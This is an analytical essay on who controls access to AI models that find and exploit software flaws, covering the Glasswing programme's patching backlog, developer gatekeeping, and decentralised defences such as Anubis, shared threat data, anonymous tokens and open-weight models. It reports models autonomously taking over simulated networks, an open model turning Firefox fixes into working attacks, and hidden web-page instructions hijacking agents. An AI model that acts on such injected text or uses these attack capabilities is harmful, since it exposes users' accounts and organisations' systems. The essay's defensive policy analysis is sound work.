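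Defenders of restricted access argue that the head start it gives members also protects outsiders. Apple's engineers may be the only people using Mythos on the iPhone's software, but everyone with an iPhone can install the fixes. A programme with 200 members could therefore protect billions of people.

Recent tests support the claim that such models would be dangerous if attackers had them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

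The test made the attack easier than usual. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But a criminal with an unfiltered copy of the models could make hundreds of attempts, and many real companies have weaker networks.

The same results suggest that a head start does not last long. Models went from beating the easy network to beating the hard one in eight months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI needed much less time. By early May, its GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. OpenAI also put filters on its model, so attackers did not get its full capabilities. The head start lasts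 until someone releases an equally capable model without effective filters.

People without access to a restricted model benefit only from the flaws that somebody repairs before attackers catch up. Suppose a company repairs 90% of the flaws it finds by that point, and 80% of its customers install the updates. That closes 72% of the openings that attackers could have used. If the company repairs only 5%, the figure is 4%. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts people who are slow to update at greater risk for a while.

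### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

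These numbers count flaws found, and there is no matching total for flaws partners have repaired, though some reports are encouraging. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times its usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, began fixing them soon after receiving the reports (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). Firefox's users got that protection without having to apply for access to the model.

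The record for other open-source software is much worse. In late summer, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and found that under 1% of the model's findings had led to a fix (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives later figures.

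| | Late August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models flagged | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside reviewers | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about ten weeks, the number of reports waiting for a fix more than doubled, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. If maintainers continued at the average rate since April, they would need more than 13 years to clear the 5,087 reports.

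Garrity's percentage is a little unfair to Anthropic, because most of the 26,153 findings were unchecked candidates. Of the confirmed flaws, about 4% had been fixed. The ledger is also out of date, since Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk, and a separate Anthropic dashboard listed 421 fixes in August. At that faster rate, clearing the backlog would still take more than four years.

The dashboard cannot include most of the 129,000 flaws the partners found, because it lists far fewer in total. Its low number of fixes is therefore evidence about Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, not about Apple's or Microsoft's repairs. A large company can assign staff to fix flaws in its own products, while a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may have only an evening a week.

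Some findings also matter less than they appear to. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings, and one was a real vulnerability. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Most of the flaws may have been hard to exploit, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

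Finding software flaws has become cheap, but checking the repairs is still expensive because a person who knows the software has to catch the mistakes that automated checks miss. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, notes that a full scan of one operating system cost under $20,000. It also describes tests in which about 20% of the patches from even the best AI system passed every automated check but were still wrong, in some cases because they fixed the symptom and left the cause.

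This weakens the case for restriction, because a head start does little for a project that cannot fix its software in time. It also weakens the case for wider access, the simplest alternative. If Anthropic had given Mythos to ten thousand more researchers in April, maintainers might have received more reports with no more time to handle them. Paying maintainers would help under either policy. At launch Anthropic promised 25 times as much in free use of its model as in donations, though in August it added a $35 million fund for open-source security. In October it acknowledged that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic (2026)).

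### Who waits

The first members were mostly very large companies. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access to Mythos could help them compete with smaller firms as well as defend against attackers. A small security firm could not buy a comparable tool, which would have put it at a disadvantage with customers.

Organisations without early access may remain at a disadvantage after the original restriction ends. Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for the current models, while newcomers face the longest and strictest review. The early members have also had months to reorganise their work around the model. The consultancy Booz Allen says a single analyst reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, work that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

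Price may keep out some organizations that Anthropic would approve, such as charities and town councils, though a bank would hardly notice the expense. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 and $100, respectively.

Organisations in poorer countries had reason to expect a longer wait. Anthropic's June expansion reached more than 15 countries but left out most of the world, though the company said it intended to go much further. In India, a country of 1.4 billion people, a "small number of undisclosed" organisations got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. People there still benefit from repairs to iPhones and Windows. They benefit much less when they rely on software that only local banks or government offices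 use, because no launch partner had a reason to examine it.

Some supporters of restricted access want the gap to last. In Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), which announces access for US government agencies, a Booz Allen executive calls finding vulnerabilities a clear US advantage that is important to maintain. Keeping a national advantage is a different aim from protecting everybody before attackers catch up, which is the aim of the head-start argument, and it gives a reason to keep excluding foreign defenders after the danger has passed.

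The October changes address many of these complaints. About six months after the first partners started, a researcher in Nairobi can apply for Defense Access and hope to hear back within two days. For ordinary defensive work, that delay seems defensible if the partners used the time to repair software that Kenyans also use. The complaint is still strong for practice attacks, because individuals cannot get approval for them.

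### The developer as a licensing body

A state that licenses locksmiths usually has to publish its criteria, treat applicants equally and defend a refusal in court. Anthropic publishes its criteria in unusual detail, but it judges applications itself. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and the rules mention no outside appeal. The company can also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

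Some of the criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. In October Anthropic listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These worries are sensible, but they could also justify refusing nearly any applicant from a country whose government Anthropic distrusts.

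Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of these decisions, because it controls when competitors can sell security products that use Mythos and already sells one itself. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs a separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can give the model their own instructions. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its own product for scanning software for flaws, and said that partners' tools would get the model soon (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). There are safety reasons to be careful about other companies' products, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has refused one to protect its own.

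The Internet Governance Project notes that under older arrangements, an independent researcher found a flaw, a separate company passed on the report, and the software's maker repaired it. Under Glasswing, Anthropic found flaws, coordinated their disclosure and decided who could use the model. It therefore knew about thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software. Somebody had to hold that information, but keeping it all in one company makes that company an attractive target.

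On the three tests, the developers have real but limited power. A rejected applicant can try OpenAI, and Hugging Face showed in July that an open-weight model may be good enough. Anthropic has wide discretion and a weak appeals process. The developers' power depends on how far ahead the restricted models are, so it is greatest just after a release and shrinks as rivals catch up.

### The non-proliferation critique

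The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the broader idea behind such programmes, which is to prevent harm by limiting how many people have a dangerous capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this non-proliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons, and argue that it concentrates power in the few who have the capability. They also argue that it makes society brittle, because people who rely on attackers lacking a capability are unprepared when attackers get it. They prefer building resilience, so that an attack does less damage whoever carries it out.

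The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies a similar argument to Mythos. It warns that limiting access hands decisions to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and draws money and attention away from patching and stronger infrastructure. One of its examples is the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

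The point about concentrated power is persuasive, and Anthropic's rules for other firms' products illustrate it. The point about neglected resilience is less persuasive. Nothing suggests that the proposed budget cut paid for restrictions on Mythos, and Glasswing was meant to find and repair flaws, which is what advocates of resilience want. A temporary restriction can allow time for that work, and the Stimson essay itself accepts that one may have been the right choice for the first model of this kind.

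The critique becomes much stronger if the restriction has no end. Each new model is more capable than the last, so a developer can always say that defenders need more time. A fixed date for wider release, or a public test of when the danger has passed, would make it easier to tell whether defenders are getting a temporary head start or a permanent privilege.

### Who controls the controllers

A restricted access programme does not restrict the company that runs it. OpenAI decides which outsiders to trust with its hacking models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, and they ran without the filters it applies to customers.

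Developers also have some choice over who tests their models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK AI Security Institute had not tested the model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The institute's findings are among the best public evidence on how dangerous these models are. If a developer can decline the institute's tests, outsiders may have to rely on the developer's own account of why access should stay restricted.

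The US government has argued in court that a developer's control over its model can endanger the state. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals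 court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning resembles Pettit's account of standby control, in which the ability to interfere matters even if nobody has used it. The same reasoning would apply to hospitals and foreign governments that depend on Claude. The Pentagon threatened the supplier and looked for another, which most of them cannot do.

But the case is a poor argument for giving the state control instead. Anthropic used its influence to refuse surveillance and weapons work, so its independence was also a check on the government. The California ruling suggests that officials were willing to punish the company for objecting. The government is also inconsistent, since it treats Anthropic as a security risk while helping the company choose who gets Specialized Access.

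That joint review is a doubtful safeguard for applicants. It may catch a dangerous organisation that Anthropic would have missed, but it also means that a foreign electricity company needs approval from both an American firm and the American government. Neither has to explain its decision to the company's customers, and each can blame the other for a refusal.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for this work. Eight months later, Anthropic still runs the programme itself. An independent body could hear appeals from rejected applicants and publish how many organisations the developers refuse, in which countries and for what reasons, without taking over every decision. If it also had members from outside the United States, a rejected hospital in Kenya, for example, could take its complaint to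 someone other than the company that refused it.

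## Decentralised and open defence

An independent appeals body would limit the power of the companies that run restricted access programmes. Supporters of decentralised defence want to go further and protect people without giving anyone that power. They often call their tools "open", but the word can mean three things.

A tool has open code (or open weights, if it is an AI model) when anyone can download, copy and change it. A defence has many independent operators when separate people decide whom to refuse and do not copy each other's decisions. It is under the user's control when the person it protects can change its rules or switch it off. A defence can have one of these features without the others:

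| Defence | Open code or weights | Independent operators | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed screening products with separate lists | No | Yes | The four firms |
| An open-source filter on thousands of websites that all import one blocklist | Yes | Barely | The websites' owners and the list's publisher |
| An open-weight model that a hospital rents from a hosting company | Yes | Yes, if several hosts compete | Mostly the host |
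| An agent on a customer's laptop that relies on a closed model | No | Partly | The customer, until the developer changes the model |

User control also depends on who counts as the user. A shop owner who runs her own filter no longer depends on Cloudflare, but a student whose shopping agent she blocks has no more control than before. The student's main gain is that the block applies to only one shop.

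### Defensive acceleration

The best-known argument for decentralised defence comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2023 he proposed a programme called d/acc, short for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which he developed in *d/acc* (2025). Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking in physical security, biology, computing and public information.

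His premise is that some inventions mainly help attackers and others mainly help defenders, so people can choose to build the protective ones first. He adds that free societies do badly where attack is easy, because their members either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who then stays in charge.

Buterin also thinks a central protector can be a source of danger. For example, he says government-funded virus research may have started the Covid pandemic, and he notes that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. He therefore favours defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

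In computing, these defences include mathematical proofs that a program lacks certain flaws, and sandboxes, which isolate a compromised program from the rest of the machine. They give nobody gatekeeping power, because an online shop that uses them can resist a break-in without deciding who may visit. They do much less to stop an agent that pays with a stolen card, or thousands of agents that each make an ordinary request.

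Some technologies are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds software flaws, for example, helps whichever side uses it first. The objection Buterin took most seriously came from AI safety researchers, who argued that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, leaving too little time to build the defences.

In reply, he proposed making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. He suggested extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to encourage them to secure it. This could increase centralisation. If the owner of the kettle shop had to pay whenever an attacker misused her server, her cheapest protection might be to hand it to a large cloud company.

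Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralised defence, but if liability were not enough, he would support a central emergency switch to pause AI development worldwide. Industrial AI chips would stop unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt an ally or single out a company, as the US government did with Anthropic in June. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the chips by refusing to sign, which could remove 90–99% of the world's computing power for a year or two.

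### Anubis

ContentDB is a free library of add-ons for an open-source game platform. Its only maintainer, rubenwardy (2026), writes in *Anubis* that AI scrapers, which copy websites in bulk, knocked it offline several times in a year. Its server costs £16 a month, and a service like Cloudflare would have almost doubled the bill. The maintainer instead installed Anubis, a free open-source filter.

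Anubis makes each suspicious visitor's computer solve a small puzzle:

1. Anubis sends the browser a string of random characters.
2. The browser adds a number to the string and runs the result through a standard function called SHA-256, which produces an unpredictable code of 64 digits.
3. The browser tries different numbers until the code begins with four zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so this takes about 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average.
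4. Anubis checks the answer with a single calculation and gives the browser a cookie, which by default lets it in for a week.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy, in *Anubis*, calculated what this would cost a large scraper. He assumed 11,508 protected websites, one for each "star" that people had given the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A free cloud machine could make about 2.1 million attempts a second, so it could solve a puzzle for every site in

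11,508 × 65,536 ÷ 2,097,152 ≈ 360 seconds.

Six minutes of free computing a week would not deter an AI company. Harder puzzles would not help much, because each extra zero a puzzle requires multiplies the work by 16 for everyone, including ordinary visitors. With six zeros, Ormandy's machine would need about eight seconds per site, and a phone 20 times slower would need nearly three minutes. People with weak devices already complain about the delay.

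Anubis nevertheless stopped many scrapers. Its creator, Xe Iaso, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common ones could not run JavaScript, the language browsers use to solve the puzzle. In practice the filter checked for a working browser, and the difficulty of the calculation hardly mattered. That advantage was bound to shrink as scrapers improved, and in August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles, after Anubis had protected it for months.

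A puzzle is an even weaker defence against theft. An agent breaking into one customer's account has to solve only one puzzle, which took Ormandy's program 17 thousandths of a second. Anubis is therefore useful against careless scrapers that overload small sites, but does little against a patient or well-funded attacker.

The puzzle spreads power more widely. The student's agent can solve it on the same terms as OpenAI's, without applying to anyone or giving a name. However, Techaro, the company that develops the filter, warns on its project page, *Anubis*, that the filter will block smaller scrapers and may block the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, unless the site owner makes an exception. It also suggests that most site owners can use Cloudflare instead.

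Some people avoid Cloudflare for reasons other than price. When bots attacked OSGeo, a foundation for open-source mapping software, lnicola pointed out in the discussion *tracsvn and gitea under ai bot attacks* that Cloudflare's proxy would be able to read all the traffic, including passwords. Running a filter locally keeps that information on the site's own machines.

### Shared threat data

Each copy of Anubis runs independently and keeps no long-term record of visitors, so a site owner who relies on it may learn about new scrapers only when the next version comes out. Techaro's *Thoth IP Reputation Service* describes the company's solution, a database that pools information from many sites. Techaro runs Thoth as a paid, closed-source service. Thoth can cause Anubis to treat a visitor as more suspicious, but it cannot make Anubis block them.

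ContentDB's maintainer avoided paying for Thoth by importing a free list of data-centre networks from GitHub. The site has open code and its own operator, but it still relies on a stranger's judgement about which networks to distrust. Mistakes in the list do little harm because they only make a puzzle more likely, and rubenwardy estimates that 95% of visitors never see one. If the student runs her agent on a rented cloud machine in a listed network, it may have to solve a puzzle, but it can still get in. A shared list would be much more dangerous if sites used it to refuse visitors.

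Open lists are also vulnerable to false reports. Suppose 20 small operators pool their reports and each has a 10% chance of noticing a given harmful agent. If the pool blocks an agent after one report, it will catch the harmful one 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time. But an attacker who joins the pool can then have any competitor's agent blocked with a single lie. Requiring more reports makes lying harder and detection worse:

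| Reports needed for a block | Chance of blocking the harmful agent | False members an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 3 | 32% | 3 |

If anyone can join for free, creating three fake members is hardly harder than creating one, so the stricter rule gives up more than half of the pool's detection for very little protection. The pool works only if somebody checks who its members are. Volunteers who maintain one open database of suspicious addresses warn that they cannot check reports for false positives, so they rate the reporters instead. Techaro plans to accept abuse reports from "trusted administrators". Both methods make the data harder to poison, but they also let someone decide whose reports count.

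Professional publishers can check their data more thoroughly. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of addresses linked to spam and malicious software, says billions of users trust its alliance with the threat-data project abuse.ch. A central publisher is also an obvious target. In 2013 Spamhaus suffered one of the largest denial-of-service attacks seen until then and turned to Cloudflare for protection.

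Senders on a Spamhaus blocklist have had little success in court. The email marketing company e360 Insight sued after Spamhaus listed it. In 2006 an American court awarded it $11.7 million because Spamhaus had stopped defending the case, but in 2011 an appeals court reduced the award to $3, finding that e360 had not proved its losses. A small developer could not wait five years for a court to settle a similar dispute.

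Sharing schemes can also fail because members take data without giving any. The US government runs a free service for exchanging threat data automatically. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the amount of data participants shared through it had fallen by more than 90% in two years, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. A scheme with many members may therefore still depend on one of them. Delay also matters, because attackers in the study by Katti and colleagues typically reached the next network within minutes.

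### Anonymous tokens

Anonymous tokens let a good visitor show a website that someone has vouched for her, without revealing who she is, whereas threat data helps the website recognise bad visitors. The main family of protocols is Privacy Pass, and the IETF published standards for it in 2024. Cloudflare's planned tokens for agents use a similar idea.

Suppose a customer's bank agrees to vouch for her.

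1. She logs in to the bank, which confirms that she is a real customer.
2. Her device invents a random number, the token, and disguises it by combining it with a second random number.
3. The bank signs the disguised number without being able to see the token underneath.
4. The device removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on the original token, which the bank has never seen.
5. Days later, her agent gives the token and signature to the kettle shop. The shop checks them with the bank's public key and learns only that the bank vouched for one of its customers.
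6. The shop records the token so that nobody can use it there again.

An example with small numbers shows how the bank can sign something it has not seen. Suppose the bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, it raises that number to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, dividing by 33 and seeing whether the remainder is the original number.

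The customer's device chooses 5 as its token and 2 as its disguise. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends the 7 to the bank. The bank calculates 7⁷ = 823,543, divides it by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14. The shop then checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, which matches the token.

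The bank has seen 7 and 28, while the shop has seen 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they cannot connect the two pairs, because a different disguise would have turned a different token into the same 7. Real systems use numbers with more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out the secret number. The bank and shop might still guess who the customer is if she spends her token seconds after getting it.

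The anonymity also protects people who misuse tokens. Suppose a bank gives each customer 50 tokens a day and a criminal controls 1,000 fake accounts. The criminal can make 50,000 anonymous visits a day, and a shop that notices the abuse cannot tell the bank which accounts to close. The bank can only give out fewer tokens or make accounts harder to open, and both would inconvenience honest customers. A token also does not show what the visitor plans to do.

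The shop still has to decide whose tokens to accept. The student could set up as an issuer in an afternoon, but so could a criminal who wanted to vouch for a million bots. So shops will accept tokens only from issuers they trust, probably the same few well-known ones. If those issuers refuse someone, the mathematics that hides her identity does not help her get in.

Device makers are well placed to become gatekeepers to websites. Since 2022, Apple's devices have been able to use Privacy Pass tokens to skip some CAPTCHAs. Apple confirms that the device is genuine, and companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly issue the tokens. This does little harm as long as people without a token can solve a puzzle instead. But if websites began to require a token, someone with an old computer might have to buy a new one to get in.

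In 2023 Google proposed a related system that would let websites ask for proof that a visitor's browser and device were genuine. Critics warned that websites would use it to exclude unusual browsers, and Google dropped the plan for the web that November.

More issuers would give people more choice but could weaken their privacy. If a shop could check each visitor for tokens from ten issuers, the combination she held would place her in one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. With 20 issuers there would be more than a million groups, which might be enough to single her out. The IETF acknowledges in its description of the system that limiting the number of issuers to protect privacy leads to centralisation.

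This conflict is less severe if the customer's device decides which token to show and shows only one. Twenty issuers would then divide visitors into only 20 groups. The customer would have some privacy and could choose among issuers, but she would still need a token from one on the shop's list.

### Agents that work for the user

People could also rely on their own agents for protection. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which a company controls and runs in its own interest, from "agent advocates", which act only for the user. An agent advocate would run on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud. It could block tracking, pay for individual articles, and combine group chats from rival messaging services, which would make it easier to leave any one service.

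An agent advocate could also turn down a suspicious seller or a scammer's agent on its user's behalf. The refusal affects only that user's dealings, and she can overrule it, so nobody gains gatekeeping power over the seller. Of the decentralised defences, this one gives the person it protects the most control.

The difficulty is ensuring that an agent reliably acts for its user. A web page can contain hidden instructions that make an agent act for an attacker, who could then access the user's email and bank account. When a large company discovers such an attack, it can update all its customers' agents within hours, while a user who runs her own may not install the fix for months. But a flaw in the company's agent exposes all its customers at once.

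Kapoor and colleagues accept that agent advocates could embolden malicious users. They propose agents that detect and intercept harmful ones, and credentials that link an agent to someone accountable for its actions. They also propose "clearinghouses", secure services that would handle transactions between agents, guard against fraud and collusion, and give victims a remedy.

If agents could not trade without a clearinghouse, it would have gatekeeping power unless they could choose another or appeal its decisions. Proponents of clearinghouses argue that they would not become new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. This is too optimistic, because a card network also has a narrow function, yet a shop that can't take cards may lose most of its online sales.

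Earlier attempts to reduce the power of digital platforms have often failed, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They think agents have a better chance because one company can build a useful agent without first attracting a large network of users. But they consider a closed model "too fragile a foundation", because its developer could change strategy and cut the agent off. They want governments to fund independent open models and affordable computing power.

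### Open-weight models on both sides

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from a few months to well over a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on nine public tests but 8–10 months on eight private ones. One likely reason is that training data can include public test questions, which would inflate models' scores. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6–18 months.

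Even the lower estimates matter for security, because AI models took only eight months to get from the UK institute's easy network to its hardest. A defender with an open model could be several months behind an attacker with unfiltered access to the best closed one. But few attackers have that access. Most outsiders must choose between a filtered closed model and an open one, and Hugging Face found in July that an open one was more useful for investigating a break-in.

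Small organisations may be unable to run the best open models themselves. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot whose predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. A hospital would probably have to rent the model from a hosting company and accept that company's rules. It could at least switch hosts and keep the same model, which it could not do with Claude.

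There is little public evidence yet of hospitals, councils or small shops defending themselves with such models, as Hugging Face did.

The evidence that open models can help attackers is more specific. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 study of Firefox, whose developers publish some security fixes in its open-source code before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker can run an open model privately, so its developer cannot monitor the work or cut off access.

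Moonshot tried to reduce this danger before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company announced the limits when it introduced the model in October. According to InternetUA, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the text and the exercises used to train the model. It wanted to keep the model's general programming ability while making it worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

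Removing specialised material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as many tasks as the unrestricted version. Moonshot says it still outperformed its predecessor. General programming skill seems to transfer to hacking, which may limit how much such removal can reduce a model's hacking ability.

The loss may also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who cannot break into one company can try another, while a hospital needs to find the flaws in the software it uses. Once Moonshot publishes the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November, a determined attacker can start training the missing skills back in. That would take more effort than removing a simple refusal filter, so the measure probably does more to stop casual misuse than organised crime.

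Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software. This is plausible, and the company describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its most powerful open-weight model. But Moonshot alone decided which abilities would be weaker in every user's copy.

The supply of future open models is also uncertain. InternetUA reports that in October China proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malicious software and on tools that find flaws automatically. If these rules covered open weights, foreign defenders could lose access to later Chinese models, though they could keep copies they already had. Kapoor and colleagues warn that users of open models depend on the decisions of Silicon Valley executives and the Chinese Communist Party. More public funding for open models would reduce that dependence but also give attackers better tools.

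### Which functions need coordination

Decentralising a defensive function has few drawbacks if the defender already has the information she needs and her mistakes affect few other people. Filtering scrapers from a small website meets both conditions, as do analysing its logs with an open-weight model, checking signatures and tokens, and using a personal agent to avoid scams. A site owner who does her own filtering may catch fewer attackers than Cloudflare would, but a visitor she wrongly refuses loses access to only one site.

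Hardening software also suits decentralisation, although it costs more. Anyone can examine open code, and every user benefits when someone repairs it. The problem is that they can benefit without paying. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. He has promoted quadratic funding, which gives extra money to projects with many small donors, but he admits that it rewards popularity and can neglect the obscure components that other software depends on.

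In his newer proposal, "deep funding", jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a particular project. AI models then estimate answers to the questions no juror considered, and the system favours the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. This might direct money to overlooked maintainers, but somebody still has to provide the money and choose the jurors.

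Defenders need to coordinate more on threat data and token issuers, because on their own they cannot easily tell false reports from true ones or careless issuers from careful ones. Buterin's earlier work suggests that groups find such negative judgements especially hard to make. In a funding experiment he advised, people could pay to reduce a project's funding, and many hated this option. He observed that even democratic organisations often let a central board decide how to respond to harm.

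The timing of security repairs needs coordination too. The Firefox attacks were possible because the repairs became public before users could install them. Developers could keep a repair secret until the update is ready, but every company that shares the affected code would then have to keep the secret and release its update at about the same time. This arrangement can be narrow and temporary, since the secrecy can end on a fixed date.

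Stopping an agent at its source is the hardest function to decentralise. Thousands of websites can each refuse a dangerous agent, but the agent can keep looking for one that will accept it. If the agent relies on a closed model, the model's developer can stop it everywhere. If it runs on downloaded weights, someone has to find the machines and get their owners, hosting companies or the police to shut them down, possibly in several countries.
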